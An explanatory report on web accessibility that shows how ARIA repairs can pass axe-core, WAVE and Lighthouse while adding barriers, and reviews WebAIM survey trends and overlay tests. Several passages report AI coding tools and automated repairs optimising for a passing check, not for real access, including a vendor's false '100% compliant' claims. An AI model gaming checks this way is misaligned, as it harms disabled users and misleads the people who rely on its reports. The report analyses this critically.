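With a real button, the browser handles both keys. A checker that presses keys, like the one Ge and colleagues built, could find the fault in the `<div>`. Deque's extension now has automated keyboard tests too, but *axe DevTools Extension v4.132.0 Release Notes* (2026) lists them among the extension's guided tests, not among axe-core's rules.

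### A name that doesn't match the visible words

```html
<!-- original -->
Quantity <input type="text">
<!-- repair -->
Quantity <input type="text" aria-label="Number of items">
```

The missing-label errors disappear from both tools, and the repair works for a blind shopper because "Number of items, edit, blank" is as clear as "Quantity" would have been. Niko sees the word "Quantity" on the screen and says "click Quantity", but no control has that name. The command may have failed before the repair too, so Niko is no better off.

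The same attribute does more damage to a control that already works. Suppose the shop has a proper button, and a tool tries to make its name more informative:

```html
<button type="button" aria-label="Buy wool scarf">Add to cart</button>
```

The voice command "click Add to cart" worked when the button took its name from its text, but it no longer does. Blind shoppers hear a good name, so testing with a screen reader alone would not reveal the problem.

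Deque University's *Elements must have their visible text as part of their accessible name* explains an axe-core rule that an element's accessible name must contain its visible words in the same order, although it may include others. A button that shows "Next Page" may have the name "Next Page in the list", but a link that shows "Next" may not have the name "OK".

Whether a scan reports the mismatch depends on the version of axe-core. Version 4.13 classes the rule as experimental and therefore leaves it off by default. According to its rule list, Deque's browser extensions turn the rule on, but a maintainer said on GitHub that the current extension did not and that paying customers had to enable it in the settings. Version 4.14 turns the rule on by default, so it should catch the renamed button.

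It should still miss the quantity field, because the rule covers only elements that can take a name from their own text, such as buttons, links and tabs, and a text box can't. W3C's *Visible label is part of accessible name*, a test rule written for use in many checkers, has the same limit. Even when every element on a page passes that rule, W3C lists the WCAG criterion as "needs further testing". WAVE marks both controls as having an ARIA label, but the tester has to compare the words.

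The right repair for the field is `<label>Quantity <input type="text"></label>`, which makes the visible word the field's accessible name. The button needs no ARIA. If the shop wants the product in the button's name, `aria-label="Add to cart: wool scarf"` gives blind shoppers that detail and still works for Niko.

### A field hidden from screen readers

The attribute `aria-hidden="true"` removes an element from the accessibility tree and leaves it on the screen. Axe-core's label rule skips fields hidden in this way, so the attribute can make an error go away:

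```html
Quantity <input type="text" aria-hidden="true">
```

This clears the missing label and causes a different violation. Axe-core reports, as serious, any element with `aria-hidden` that the Tab key can still reach, because a screen reader user can land on it and hear nothing useful. A tool working through the list of errors can clear that one too:

```html
Quantity <input type="text" aria-hidden="true" tabindex="-1">
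```

Axe-core now reports no issues. A blind shopper could previously reach the unnamed field and perhaps guess its purpose, but now finds no field on the page. A sighted keyboard user can see the field but can't reach it, and mouse users notice no difference.

WAVE is harder to satisfy in this case. It may still report the missing label, because WebAIM describes that error without any exception for hidden fields. WAVE also marks the hidden element with an ARIA item. Hack for LA's *ARIA hidden* (2026) reproduces the item's text, which warns that hidden content must not include links or form controls, but the item appears for any use of `aria-hidden`, correct or not.

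Axe-core catches some of the worst cases. It rates `aria-hidden` on the whole page body as critical. It also reports a button whose only text is hidden, because the browser skips hidden text when it computes the button's name, leaving the button without one. But if a tool hid a line of ordinary text such as "Dry clean only", no axe-core rule would apply, because the text needs no name and contains nothing that Tab can reach.

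The field needs the same `<label>` as before. `aria-hidden` is meant for content that would only repeat or clutter what a screen reader speaks, such as an arrow icon beside a link's text.

### A list of links turned into a menu

The shop's navigation is a plain list of links, and its roles are correct. But people call such a list a menu, and ARIA has a role with that name:

```html
<!-- original -->
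<nav><ul>
  <li><a href="/coats">Coats</a></li>
  <!-- 29 more links -->
</ul></nav>
<!-- repair -->
<nav><ul role="menu">
  <li role="none"><a role="menuitem" href="/coats">Coats</a></li>
  <!-- 29 more links -->
</ul></nav>
```

If the AI tool adds `role="menu"` to the list but leaves the links alone, axe-core reports a critical violation, because a menu must contain menu items, and WAVE reports a "Broken ARIA menu". Adding the missing roles, the obvious fix, clears both errors but makes the navigation worse.

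WAVE then shows an "ARIA menu" item. According to its text, copied in Hack for LA's *ARIA menu* (2026), the role is for application menus, like those in desktop software, which are "NOT for navigation links on a web site". People move between items in an application menu with the arrow keys, not Tab.

An experienced screen reader user who hears "menu" will therefore press the down arrow. Inside a menu, many screen readers pass arrow keys to the page, but this page has no script to handle them, so nothing happens. The thirty links have also become menu items, so they no longer appear in the screen reader's list of links. A sighted keyboard user can still tab through them.

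The right repair is to remove the added roles. If the shop also wants to help people who have to press Tab through thirty links in a row, it could add a skip link.

### Who gains and who loses

A repair can remove a barrier, leave it unchanged or add one, and a single line of code can do all three for different people. In the table, a dash means the repair has little or no effect on that group.

| Repair | Screen reader user | Sighted keyboard user | Voice control user |
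|---|---|---|---|
| Photo given `alt="image"` | Unchanged | – | – |
| Photo given `alt=""` | Unchanged or worse | – | – |
| `<div>` given a button role and tab stop | Mostly removed | Unchanged | Removed |
| Quantity field named "Number of items" | Removed | – | Unchanged |
| Working button renamed "Buy wool scarf" | – | – | Added |
| Quantity field hidden and out of the tab order | Added | Added | Added |
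| Links given menu roles | Added | – | – |

With its default settings, axe-core 4.13 should report no violations for any of these rows, and version 4.14 should change only the result for the fifth. The number of errors a repair clears is also a poor guide to its value. Adding `alt="image"` cleared a critical axe-core error but helped nobody, while adding the button role and tab stop cleared no errors but helped two groups of people.

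The same goes for the Lighthouse score. The shop page started at 77. If a tool gives the photo an empty `alt` and hides the quantity field as described above, the photo passes its audit and the label audit no longer applies. The page would then score 100, although a blind shopper would find it harder to use than before.

### A page built to be unusable

In 2019, web developer Manuel Matuzović published *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score*. He started with a simple, accessible page containing a heading, a link, some text and a short form. He then changed it to shut out one group of people after another, running Lighthouse along the way.

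Manuel Matuzović built a deliberately inaccessible web page that scored 100 in Lighthouse, Google's automated checker. He hid the page with HTML's `hidden` attribute and used a script to bring it back, so anyone whose browser failed to load the script saw a blank page. He put `aria-hidden="true"` on the page body, which removed everything from the accessibility tree. He removed the outline that shows keyboard users which element has focus, and added a script that canceled every key press. He also hid the mouse pointer and disabled clicking. For people who use Windows' high contrast mode, he made the text the same color as the background. He then reduced the opacity of the whole page to 3%, which left the text almost invisible to everyone.

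Lighthouse had begun to flag both the `aria-hidden` trick and the faint text by the time Matuzović updated the article in October 2021. He got around the first check by setting `tabindex="-1"` on the link, the text field and the button, and the second by fading the page with a different CSS property, `filter`, which the contrast test did not account for.

He showed the scores in a talk of the same title, published by Conffab about two and a half years after the original article. This time he put `aria-hidden` on a container around the content because he knew the attribute wasn't allowed on the body. Lighthouse gave the page 95 and flagged focusable elements in the hidden content. Once he dealt with those, the score returned to 100. The faint text lowered it to 94, and switching to `filter` restored it. He reported the gap to axe-core's developers, who said they would look at it, although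 `filter` was harder to handle than ordinary opacity.

In the talk he also tried two other checkers. Deque's axe extension found one issue, the lack of a way to skip repeated content. He added a skip link that led nowhere, and axe then found no issues. WAVE reported the skip link as broken, so he made it point to itself, and that error disappeared.

Later versions changed the result, but each time Matuzović needed only a small edit to undo the change. These tests date from 2021 and the tools have added rules since, so the same page might score lower today. It is also a single page that an expert built to beat the test, so it doesn't show how often ordinary sites do such things. Matuzović uses all three checkers and didn't intend the page as an attack on them. He was criticizing people who see a perfect score and do no further testing.

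### When ARIA is the right repair

Most of the harmful repairs above use ARIA to replace information that was already correct or to describe behavior the page doesn't have. ARIA works when it adds something HTML can't express and the page does what the attributes describe.

Error messages are a good example. If a shopper types "two" into the quantity field, the shop might respond like this:

```html
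<label>Quantity <input type="text" aria-describedby="qty-error"></label>
<p id="qty-error">Enter a number from 1 to 10.</p>
```

A sighted shopper sees the message under the field. The `aria-describedby` attribute links the message to the field in code, so a screen reader can speak the message when the shopper returns to the field. *What is ARIA*, a guide from the Massachusetts state government, recommends the attribute for both hints and error messages. The attribute sets the field's description, which the browser computes separately from the name, so the field keeps the name "Quantity" and voice control still works.

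ARIA can also extend a visible name without contradicting it. A cart with five products has five buttons marked "Remove", and a blind shopper moving from button to button hears the same word five times. The developer can build a longer name out of text already on the page:

```html
<h3 id="item1">Wool scarf</h3>
<button type="button" id="remove1" aria-labelledby="remove1 item1">Remove</button>
```

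The browser builds the button's accessible name from its own text followed by the heading's, which gives "Remove Wool scarf". Because the name begins with the visible word, the voice command "click Remove" still matches. An `aria-label` is also safe on an icon-only button, which has no visible text for the label to conflict with.

For a list of links that opens and closes, the appropriate attribute is `aria-expanded` on the button that opens it, and the links keep their native link role. `role="menu"` can be appropriate in an application such as a web-based word processor, if the developer writes the script that handles the arrow keys.

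Using ARIA correctly takes more judgment than filling in a missing attribute. In *When LLM-Generated Code Perpetuates User Interface Accessibility Barriers*, Guriţă and Vatavu (2025) found that the versions of ChatGPT and Claude they tested could suggest fixes for contrast and HTML structure but struggled with ARIA. Even correct ARIA can fail, because browsers and assistive technology don't support all of it equally well. W3C leaves workarounds for those gaps out of its example code and tells developers to test the code with assistive technology before using it on a live site.

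## What surveys of a million home pages show

Matuzović built his page to beat the checkers, so it can't show how common errors are on ordinary sites. Researchers measure that by running a checker on very large numbers of pages. The best-known survey is the WebAIM Million, for which WebAIM has scanned the home pages of a million of the most popular websites every February since 2019.

### How WebAIM makes the survey

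WebAIM takes its list of sites from Tranco, which merges several rankings of popular websites into one. For the 2025 edition, WebAIM left out sites without a home page, pages that returned an error, pages with fewer than ten HTML elements, and pages with more than 5,000 links to a single domain, a tactic for raising search rankings. WAVE scans the rendered pages, so the results cover content that a site's scripts add.

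WebAIM reports the average number of errors per page and the share of pages with at least one detected WCAG failure. A page with one low-contrast caption counts the same toward that share as a page with three hundred unlabeled links. Neither figure includes WAVE's alerts.

In the first edition, WebAIM explained that it scanned only home pages because people visit them most, developers give them the most attention, and research had found that errors on a home page correlate with errors elsewhere on the site. The survey would still miss the wool shop's scarf, which is not on the home page.

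For *State of Ecommerce Accessibility 2026*, Davies (2026) ran Lighthouse and axe-core on 59,400 product pages from Shopify and WooCommerce stores in the top million. About 96% had at least one detected failure at level A or AA, almost exactly WebAIM's 2026 figure for home pages, and 64% had at least one fault that axe-core rates critical. The match suggests that home pages are not unusually bad, although a measure that nearly every page fails can show little difference between the two kinds of page.

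### The rise in 2026

Ott (2026), in *This, Still Not for Everyone*, lists the share of failing pages for each year. The error counts come from WebAIM.

| Scan | Home pages with a detected WCAG failure | Detected errors per page |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 97.8% | 59.6 |
| 2020 | 98.1% | 60.9 |
| 2021 | 97.4% | 51.4 |
| 2022 | 96.8% | 50.8 |
| 2023 | 96.3% | 50.0 |
| 2024 | 95.9% | 56.8 |
| 2025 | 94.8% | 51.0 |
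| 2026 | 95.9% | 56.1 |

The share of failing pages fell every year from 2021 to 2025, then returned to its 2024 level. That rise was only about one percentage point, but it cut the share of pages with no detected failure by about a fifth, from 5.2% to 4.1%. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) calls the result a significant setback.

Ott thinks a statistician would probably call the rise normal variation. Random sampling can't explain it, because chance would move the share by only a few hundredths of a point in a sample of a million pages. A change in method could explain it. In 2024, WebAIM adopted the Tranco list and more thorough tests, and errors rose 13.6%. WebAIM wrote that the new method may account for some of that increase.

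A stricter checker seems less likely to explain the 2026 results, because it would probably have raised the averages for .gov and .edu home pages too. Both fell slightly between 2025 and 2026, according to QualityLogic's *Accessibility Industry Update* (2026), a newsletter from a software testing company. The average for .gov home pages went from 19.6 errors to 18.5, and the average for .edu went from 23.6 to 23.0.

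The average home page also grew to 1,437 elements, according to *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026). That is 14.3% more than the average of 1,257 in the 2025 edition. The 2026 report gives the one-year increase as 22.5%, and most coverage of the survey repeats that percentage. But 22.5% is the increase from the 2024 average of 1,173, so it appears to cover two years.

Six types of error make up 96% of everything WAVE detects. Wissiak, in *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report*, gives the 2026 figures for each:

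| Type of error | Home pages affected, 2025 | Home pages affected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-contrast text | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| Missing alternative text | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Missing form labels | 48.2% | 51.0% |
| Links with no text | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Buttons with no text | 29.6% | 30.6% |
| Missing document language | 15.8% | 13.5% |

Low contrast accounts for roughly four of the five extra errors per page. The average page had about 34 instances of it in 2026, up from 29.6.

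### Do ARIA attributes cause errors?

ARIA use has grown much faster than the pages themselves. The average home page had 48 ARIA attributes in 2021, 106 in 2025 and 133 in 2026. In the 2026 survey, pages with ARIA averaged 59.1 errors, compared with 42 on pages without it.

These two averages are poor evidence that ARIA causes errors. Large pages have more controls, and so more ARIA, but they also have more content of every kind, and so more errors. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026), an article from a web development company, follows the figures with the statement that "wrong ARIA is worse than no ARIA". That can be true, as the menu roles on the shop page showed, but the averages don't establish it.

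WebAIM cautioned in 2025 that pages with ARIA are more complex, so the ARIA did not necessarily introduce the errors. *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build* (McSaveney, 2026) reports the same caution in the new edition. The 2025 results for document types show why this caution matters. Pages that declared the HTML5 document type averaged 51.2 errors, compared with 48.6 for pages with other document types, even though the declaration is a single line at the top of a file and doesn't affect a page's labels or colors. The HTML5 pages were also nearly twice as large, with 1,302 elements compared with 705.

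The kinds of error WAVE finds also make ARIA an unlikely cause. ARIA doesn't change the color of text or remove an image's `alt` attribute or the page's language. It can clear some common errors, since WAVE accepts an `aria-label` as a form field's label. Errors outside the six common types, such as a broken ARIA menu, make up only 4% of the total, or about two per page. The ARIA errors that WAVE reports can therefore explain very little of the gap of 17.

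If ARIA were the main cause, the gap in errors between pages with and without it should also have kept widening as pages used more of it. According to WebAIM, pages with ARIA had 41% more errors than other pages in 2021, 70% more in 2022 and more than twice as many in 2025, but the difference fell back to 41% in 2026, when pages used more ARIA than ever.

The gap narrowed because pages without ARIA went from 27 errors to 42, while pages with ARIA went only from 57 to 59. *The WebAIM report says accessibility is getting worse* (2026) puts the share of pages using ARIA at 82.7%, up from 79.4% the year before. Weighted by those shares, pages without ARIA account for more than half of the overall increase in errors, although they were only about a fifth of the sample. Some of their increase may come from cleaner pages adopting ARIA and so moving into the other group. Either way, it is hard to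 attribute the 2026 rise to ARIA.

In WebAIM's 2025 survey, 4.5% of home pages had an ARIA menu, and 35% of those menus introduced barriers because they lacked the markup and interactions that a menu needs. The fault is in the ARIA itself, so page size doesn't distort this count. The true proportion is probably higher, because a menu with all the right roles but no script for the arrow keys, like the one on the shop page, does not trigger WAVE's error.

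The overlay company accessiBe responded to the ARIA finding because it expected people to use the finding against automated tools. Its article, *The web got harder to navigate this year*, was written by a longtime screen reader user, who accepts that the averages don't establish a cause. The writer agrees from experience that bad ARIA misleads people by making a screen reader announce the wrong thing or skip content, and concludes that automation needs to be tested by specialists who rely on assistive technology.

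accessiBe is right that the averages are not evidence against automated repair, because they don't separate ARIA that a developer wrote from ARIA that a tool added. For the same reason, they are no evidence that accessiBe's own ARIA is any better, and the company sells the kind of testing it recommends.

### Did AI-written code cause the rise?

In the passage McSaveney quotes, WebAIM wrote that the 2026 reversal probably reflects more reliance on third-party frameworks and libraries and on "automated or AI-assisted coding practices". It also used the term "vibe coding", which usually means generating a page from a prompt and publishing it with little review. Gullo (2026) argues with more certainty in *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It* that a model trained on the average web page reproduces its faults, and that AI now produces pages faster than people can keep them accessible.

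There is good evidence that AI tools write inaccessible pages. For *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026), researchers had coding agents build 90 websites across three projects. Eighty got a perfect score on the functional tests, but none was fully accessible. The sites averaged 80 accessibility violations each, and blind testers confirmed that they were inaccessible. In one group of 30 configurations, 8 produced buttons with no name and 6 produced malformed ARIA grids or menus.

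Asking AI coding tools for accessibility doesn't necessarily help. AudioEye asked five of them to build a news site, an online store and a financial services site that met WCAG. None of the tools met basic standards, according to KESQ's *Study* (2026). AudioEye sells accessibility repairs, so it had an interest in that result, but the result is consistent with the independent study's.

Results also vary widely between AI tools. The GAAD Foundation runs a benchmark that asks dozens of models for web pages without mentioning accessibility, then scans the code with axe-core. Agiledrop describes the results as wildly inconsistent. In a study that Aljedaani and Mollik reviewed, sites from Wix's AI builder averaged 33.6 errors and sites from Framer's averaged 63.8. Wix's sites always included alternative text, while Framer's never did. Whether AI raises or lowers the web's average error count may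 therefore depend on which tools site owners choose.

AI could explain the rise in WebAIM's figures only if enough leading sites also used it to rebuild their home pages between February 2025 and February 2026. Nobody has measured that. The *Accessibility* chapter (2025) of HTTP Archive's Web Almanac, an annual report on how people build websites, states that there is no reliable way to tell whether AI helped create a site.

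The indirect evidence is mixed. In the same chapter, sites on .ai domains scored better than every other group except .edu and .gov. HTTP Archive considers it very likely that companies selling AI products used AI on their own sites. Those companies also tend to be new and well funded, which alone could explain the good scores. Wissiak notes that home pages built with React and Next.js, frameworks that many AI coding tools use by default, had significantly fewer errors than average in 2026.

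Page growth may be a simpler explanation. If elements had contained errors at the same rate in 2026 as in 2025, a page of 1,437 elements would have had about 58 errors, slightly more than the 56.1 that WAVE found, so the count could rise without the code getting worse. AI may still have contributed by making it easier to add things to a page. In a survey of 2,530 digital professionals by Level Access, an accessibility vendor, 51% of those using AI said it had sped up development, but only 30% said it had sped up testing. That fits with teams building more than they check, but it doesn't connect AI to any page in WebAIM's sample.

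### ARIA and overlays in the Web Almanac

Each month, HTTP Archive runs Lighthouse on about 17 million sites, including pages other than their home pages. The median Lighthouse accessibility score rose by about 1% in 2025, to just over 85.

ARIA is as widespread in HTTP Archive's data as in WebAIM's sample. About 70% of desktop sites used `aria-label` and 66% used `aria-hidden`. More than half had at least one element with `role="button"`, up about 4% in a year. HTTP Archive finds this worrying because the role often sits on a `<div>` where a real button would have worked, as in the wool shop's "Add to cart" repair.

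Overlays are much rarer. About 2% of desktop sites had one in 2025, and only 0.2% of the thousand most popular sites did. UserWay, accessiBe, AudioEye and EqualWeb supplied most of them. Overlays therefore can't be responsible for much of the ARIA on the web, and even a very good or very bad one would hardly change the averages in either survey.

### Repairs the surveys can't see

A survey that uses an automated checker misses whatever the checker misses. In 2025, the median Lighthouse score rose, and the share of sites that removed the browser's default focus outline also rose, reaching 67%. Some of those sites provide another visible indicator, but a site without one can still score 100, as Matuzović's page did.

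Markup that passes a checker but fails disabled users is even harder to count, because it removes the error that the survey would have recorded. In an earlier edition of the Almanac, HTTP Archive warned that better scores could mean "developers are doing a better job of subverting the rule engine". AI may make this more common. McSaveney quotes Andrew Chung, the chief product officer of Level Access, who wrote that AI coding assistants "optimize for a passing check, not a correct experience". This is an opinion from someone whose company sells accessibility testing, and neither survey could confirm or refute it.

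In WebAIM's 2025 sample, the average home page had 51 errors, including 11 images without alternative text. If every site had used a tool that added `alt="image"` to those images, the average would have dropped to about 40 errors, a bigger improvement than any in the survey's history, but the added text would not have told blind visitors what the pictures showed.

A rise in detected errors is better evidence of a change in real barriers than a fall is. Fixes that satisfy WAVE without removing barriers can only lower the count, so they can't explain the 2026 increase, and disabled visitors probably did meet more barriers on the average page. A fall could come from real repairs or from fixes that only satisfied WAVE.

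As a partial safeguard, WebAIM separately counts questionable alternative text, such as "image", "blank", a file name, or words that repeat the text beside the picture. In 2025 this applied to 13.4% of images with alternative text, and the imaginary repair would have more than doubled that figure. HTTP Archive found that about 8.5% of alternative texts end in a file extension such as .jpg, typically because publishing software inserts the file name automatically. WebAIM also reports that about one in ten skip links is broken, even though the markup is present.

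The count still misses empty `alt` attributes and fluent descriptions that don't match the picture. In 2026 the share of alternative text flagged as questionable fell to 10.8%, and fewer pages had missing alternative text, even though most of the survey's other figures got worse. Site owners writing better descriptions would produce that pattern, but so would AI tools filling the gaps with plausible sentences nobody checks. Telling the two apart would require comparing a sample of the descriptions with the pictures.

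## How overlays work and what controlled tests found

A controlled test can show whether an overlay helps by comparing the same page with the overlay off and on, which a survey of home pages doesn't do. Few people have run such tests, and their results are easier to interpret after following the overlay's script through a page like the wool shop's.

### From one line of code to a changed page

To install an overlay, the shop's owner adds a line like this to the site:

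```html
<script src="https://overlay.example/widget.js" async></script>
```

Overlay prices usually start at about $50 a month, according to Daniela Kubesch's *Accessibility Overlays through a Scientific Lens* (2024), a talk about her master's research. Each visitor's browser downloads the overlay's script from the vendor's server and runs it. Visitors get the page as the developer wrote it until the script has run, and they get no repairs if the download fails. Roselli's *Overlays Underwhelm at ID24*, a conference talk from September 2022, includes a screenshot of a browser that could not load accessiBe's script. Arizona State University's *Caution About Accessibility Overlays* warns that running an overlay script can also slow a page down badly.

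The script then searches the DOM for faults, using coded rules like those in an automated checker. On the shop page, it finds a photo without alternative text and a field without a name. It may also detect that the "Add to cart" `<div>` has a click script. Because it runs in the browser, it can read the size, color and position of text, so it may classify a short bold line as a heading.

The script can easily detect a missing description or label, but it has to guess what the text should be. It can send the photo to an image recognition model to get a description, and it can use the word beside the quantity field as the field's label. The University of Iowa calls the result a temporary "best guess".

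The script writes its guesses into the DOM, where the shop page might now look like this:

```html
<img src="IMG_4471.jpg" alt="Green scarf on a wooden table">
Quantity <input type="text" aria-label="Quantity">
<div class="btn" role="button" tabindex="0"
     onclick="addToCart()">Add to cart</div>
```

ARIA can't make the `<div>` respond to the keyboard, but an overlay can also add a script that puts the scarf in the cart when someone presses Enter or the space bar. The browser updates the accessibility tree to match the new DOM, and a screen reader then announces the photo's description, the field's name and the button. An overlay that did all of this correctly would remove all three of the page's barriers.

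A floating button, usually in a corner of the screen, also appears and opens the settings menu. The overlay then has to detect and process changes to the page. For example, if a shopper types "two" into the quantity field, the shop's own code may add an error message. Browsers can alert a script whenever the DOM changes, but Boston Web Group, a web agency, writes that overlays often miss these updates, so a screen reader may never announce the error. The site can also undo a repair by replacing an element with a new copy that lacks the added attributes. The script starts again when the shopper opens another page.

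### What the menu can reach and what the repair can reach

Vendors sell the settings menu and the automatic repair as one product, but the two do different jobs. The menu changes how the page looks or reads it aloud, and only for a visitor who opens it and chooses a setting. The automatic repair changes the code that assistive technology depends on, often without the visitor knowing. In some products, part of the repair runs only after the visitor turns on a screen reader mode.

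An overlay menu can help a shopper who finds the text too small and doesn't know how to enlarge it. It helps less if the shopper has already set up their own computer. Groves points out that a person who needs high contrast on one website needs it on every website and in every other program, so the setting belongs in the operating system or the browser. He found that overlay menus almost never matched the options built into those. Carleton University's *Overly overlaid with over-promising* (2026) describes how impressive such a menu looks at first and why the university decided not to use one. One of Bailey's questions for judging similar products is whether the browser already does the same thing, but Bailey still advises people to use anything that works for them.

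The menus can have barriers of their own. In one overlay's menu, Roselli measured white text on a pale background at a contrast of 1.2 to 1, far below the 4.5 to 1 that level AA requires. Another overlay had a "Stop Animations" button that did not stop the video playing on the page.

Automatic repair can reach much more, but it is limited by what it can detect. The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) says that "if you cannot accurately test for it, you cannot accurately fix it". Anything checkers miss, such as an unsuitable description or an illogical reading order, is also hard for an overlay to repair.

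Browsers also limit what overlays can fix. Online shops often show a payment form in a frame supplied by another company, and browsers don't allow a script on the shop's page to read or alter the frame's contents. An overlay that made the rest of the shop accessible could still leave a blind customer stuck at the payment step. PDF files open outside the page and need separate repair.

| Problem at the wool shop | Settings menu | Automatic repair |
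|---|---|---|
| Text too small | Yes, if the shopper opens it | Rarely |
| Photo without a description | No | Yes, if the guess is right |
| Quantity field without a name | No | Usually, from the nearby text |
| "Add to cart" ignores the keyboard | No | Yes, if the script recognizes the button |
| Unlabeled field in another company's payment form | No | No |
| Delivery charge only on the "About us" page | No | No |

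accessiBe's terms of service from December 2020, which Roselli reproduces, added conditions of their own. A customer's site had to use only HTML, with no errors or warnings in W3C's validation tools, and accessiBe did not support Canvas or SVG, two common ways of drawing graphics. Two months later the company's home page told customers that its product covered WCAG 2.1 at level AA, a type of claim that the US Federal Trade Commission later challenged.

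### Three overlays on two deliberately broken sites

Hartman and Gorichanaz (2025), in *Evaluating AI-Powered Website Accessibility Overlays*, built two websites with different layouts, planted known accessibility errors in both, and added three AI-powered overlays. They then tested the sites with automated tools and by hand, using a keyboard and a screen reader. Planting the errors avoided the need to find an ordinary website's faults, some of which even expert auditors miss.

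Automated tests showed better accessibility with the overlays on, but keyboard and screen reader tests found that major errors remained. The overlays did best at adding alternative text and correcting form fields, although Hartman and Gorichanaz found "substantial drawbacks" even there.

Hartman and Gorichanaz published a fuller account, *Future Imperfect?*, in June 2026. It covers tests on a variety of devices and platforms and separates the errors by severity. The overlays corrected some moderate errors with simple solutions, again mainly in alternative text and form labels. Many severe errors remained, even when an overlay reported that the page was "100% compliant". The two papers appear to describe the same experiment, so they count as one piece of evidence.

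On the shop page, an overlay that fixed only the photo's missing description and the unlabeled field would raise the page's Lighthouse score from 77 to 100. It would still leave a severe error, because a sighted keyboard user couldn't put a scarf in the cart. The overlays in Hartman and Gorichanaz's study did best at the same two repairs that would raise the score.

The "100% compliant" report has a similar weakness if it comes from the vendor's own scan, as seems likely. An overlay repairs what its rules detect, so a later scan with the same rules will find very few problems, even if the page has other faults.

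How many errors an overlay fixes in a test like this depends on which errors the researchers plant, as with the British government's page of deliberate barriers. That choice matters much less to the finding about compliance reports, because one severe error on a page is enough to make a report of full compliance wrong. Vendors update their products often, so newer versions may do better. But Hartman and Gorichanaz first published their results in October 2025, so the overlays they tested were probably fairly recent.

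### What the automatic changes did to a festival's website

To examine individual repairs more closely, Kubesch bought several overlays and added them to a copy of a German-language music festival website. She first evaluated the copy against WCAG 2.1 level AA, with automated tools and by hand, then repeated the test with each overlay. She never opened the overlays' settings menus, so the tests measured only the changes the scripts made automatically. In a separate part of the research, 21 people with visual impairments tried the websites.

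The original site had 26 violations at levels A and AA. The overlays made two success criteria pass, which left 24 violations. One overlay also used so much ARIA that two other criteria began to fail, which brought the total back to 26.

Those totals appear to count failed criteria rather than individual faults, so they don't reflect partial repairs. An overlay that wrote perfect descriptions for nineteen of twenty photos would not change the total. Neither would an overlay that added faults under a criterion the page already failed. Kubesch's examples are therefore more informative than the totals.

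**Headings.** On the site's press page, one overlay turned the opening sentence of a paragraph into a level-four heading. It did the same to a sentence in bold, the links for downloading PDFs and the text of the cookie banner, and it moved two real headings from level two to level three. These changes added several false stops for screen reader users who jump between headings. A checker may flag that the page now skips a level, but it can't detect that a sentence is not a heading.

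One automatically generated description called an illustration of a human ear surrounded by sound waves "A close-up of a cat's face". Another described a photo of musicians as "A group of people in a room", without mentioning that everyone was holding an instrument. Any ordinary checker would pass both descriptions. Image recognition has improved since then, and a current model would probably recognize the ear. The second description is harder to fix because it is accurate but omits what matters on a music festival's website, and a model that receives only the picture may have no information about where it appears.

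The festival's menu appeared beside the button that opened it, but in the code it came after everything else on the page, so screen reader users who opened it had to go to the bottom of the page to find it. One overlay partly solved this by moving keyboard focus into the menu and keeping it there. But it treated the menu as a pop-up that closes after a few seconds, so the focus sometimes jumped unexpectedly for screen reader users.

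In an example from Kubesch's talk, an overlay made hard-to-read text on top of an image readable by putting a black background behind it. The overlay didn't have to measure the text's contrast against the image, because a solid background makes the contrast certain. This is probably the clearest success in the talk, and it required no judgment about what the text or the picture meant.

### An overlay that raised the error count

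An overlay does not always improve a checker's results. In his 2022 talk, Roselli showed what three checkers reported on one page before and after he ran accessiBe:

| Checker | Violations without accessiBe | Violations with accessiBe |
|---|---|---|
| axe | 4 | 12 |
| ARC Toolkit | 19 | 38 |
| WAVE | 0 | 0 |

WAVE reported one contrast error, which Roselli kept separate from the other results. He suspected that accessiBe was feeding WAVE false information, and WAVE showed a warning when he ran it as a bookmarklet, a small script stored as a browser bookmark. A simpler possibility is that WAVE's rules don't cover the faults the other two tools reported, since it found nothing wrong before the overlay ran.

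This test covered one page and one product, and accessiBe has had four years to change its code. Roselli is a long-standing critic of overlays. The counts don't separate faults in the overlay's own button and menu from faults it introduced elsewhere, and they don't show how serious the new faults were.

These results differ from those of Hartman and Gorichanaz, whose automated tests improved with overlays on, probably because the sites started in different conditions. Hartman and Gorichanaz had filled their sites with errors, including missing descriptions and labels that an overlay can clear. Axe found only four violations on Roselli's page, so the overlay had few errors to clear, and each element it added could introduce another. An overlay may therefore be riskier for a fairly clean site than for a very bad one.

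### Overlays on state government websites

Researchers can control the faults on test sites they build or copy, but real sites contain much more. In 2025, accessibility specialists Alison Walden and Matt Vitale studied US state government websites and noticed that some used overlays. They describe the results in *Why Accessibility Overlays Don’t Work* (2026), a guest article for the Law Office of Lainey Feingold.

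Across the state sites, menus and other important functions often failed for people using a keyboard or a screen reader. Links had unclear labels, and form fields had missing or incorrect ones. Some important information existed only in inaccessible PDFs. Of these problems, overlays handle form labels best, and they cannot fix the PDFs. Walden and Vitale found that the overlays' features did not solve the sites' existing problems. Some features made the content harder to read or broke parts of a site.

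A year later, fewer states were using overlays. Officials may have found them disappointing, but states had other reasons to remove them. State and local governments face an April 2027 deadline to meet new federal technical standards for their websites, and at least one state officially discourages overlays. The Illinois technology department's *Accessibility Overlays* advises against using them on state websites, though it says they may eventually become effective.

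Walden and Vitale's work is weaker evidence about cause than a planted-error test, because nobody chose at random which states would have an overlay. It is also on the website of a lawyer who calls overlays a global threat to ethical disability inclusion in technology. But it covers sites people have to use, and its main finding, that serious barriers remained, matches the laboratory tests.

### The vendors' case

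Vendors argue that without an overlay, a site would often get no repairs at all. *Web Accessibility and Layered Approaches*, a paper from accessiBe, points to the many businesses that build their own sites with WordPress, Wix or Squarespace. Most of their owners don't write code, and drag-and-drop tools don't by themselves make a page accessible. An expert can correct the source by hand, but an AI overlay, which adds a layer of repaired code on top, takes minutes to install and costs much less.

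Silktide, which sells an accessibility checker and calls overlays "accessibility theater", acknowledges that some organizations can't access their site's code and use an overlay in good faith while they wait for proper fixes. It adds that AI image descriptions are improving and might help when an image has none.

The tests partly support the argument that an overlay is better than nothing. The overlays Hartman and Gorichanaz tested corrected some descriptions and labels, and a blind shopper who hears "Quantity" today is better off than one who waits a year for a developer to fix the label. But the argument holds only if the overlay does no damage elsewhere. One overlay Kubesch tested broke as many criteria as it repaired, and some overlays on the state sites interfered with functions that had worked.

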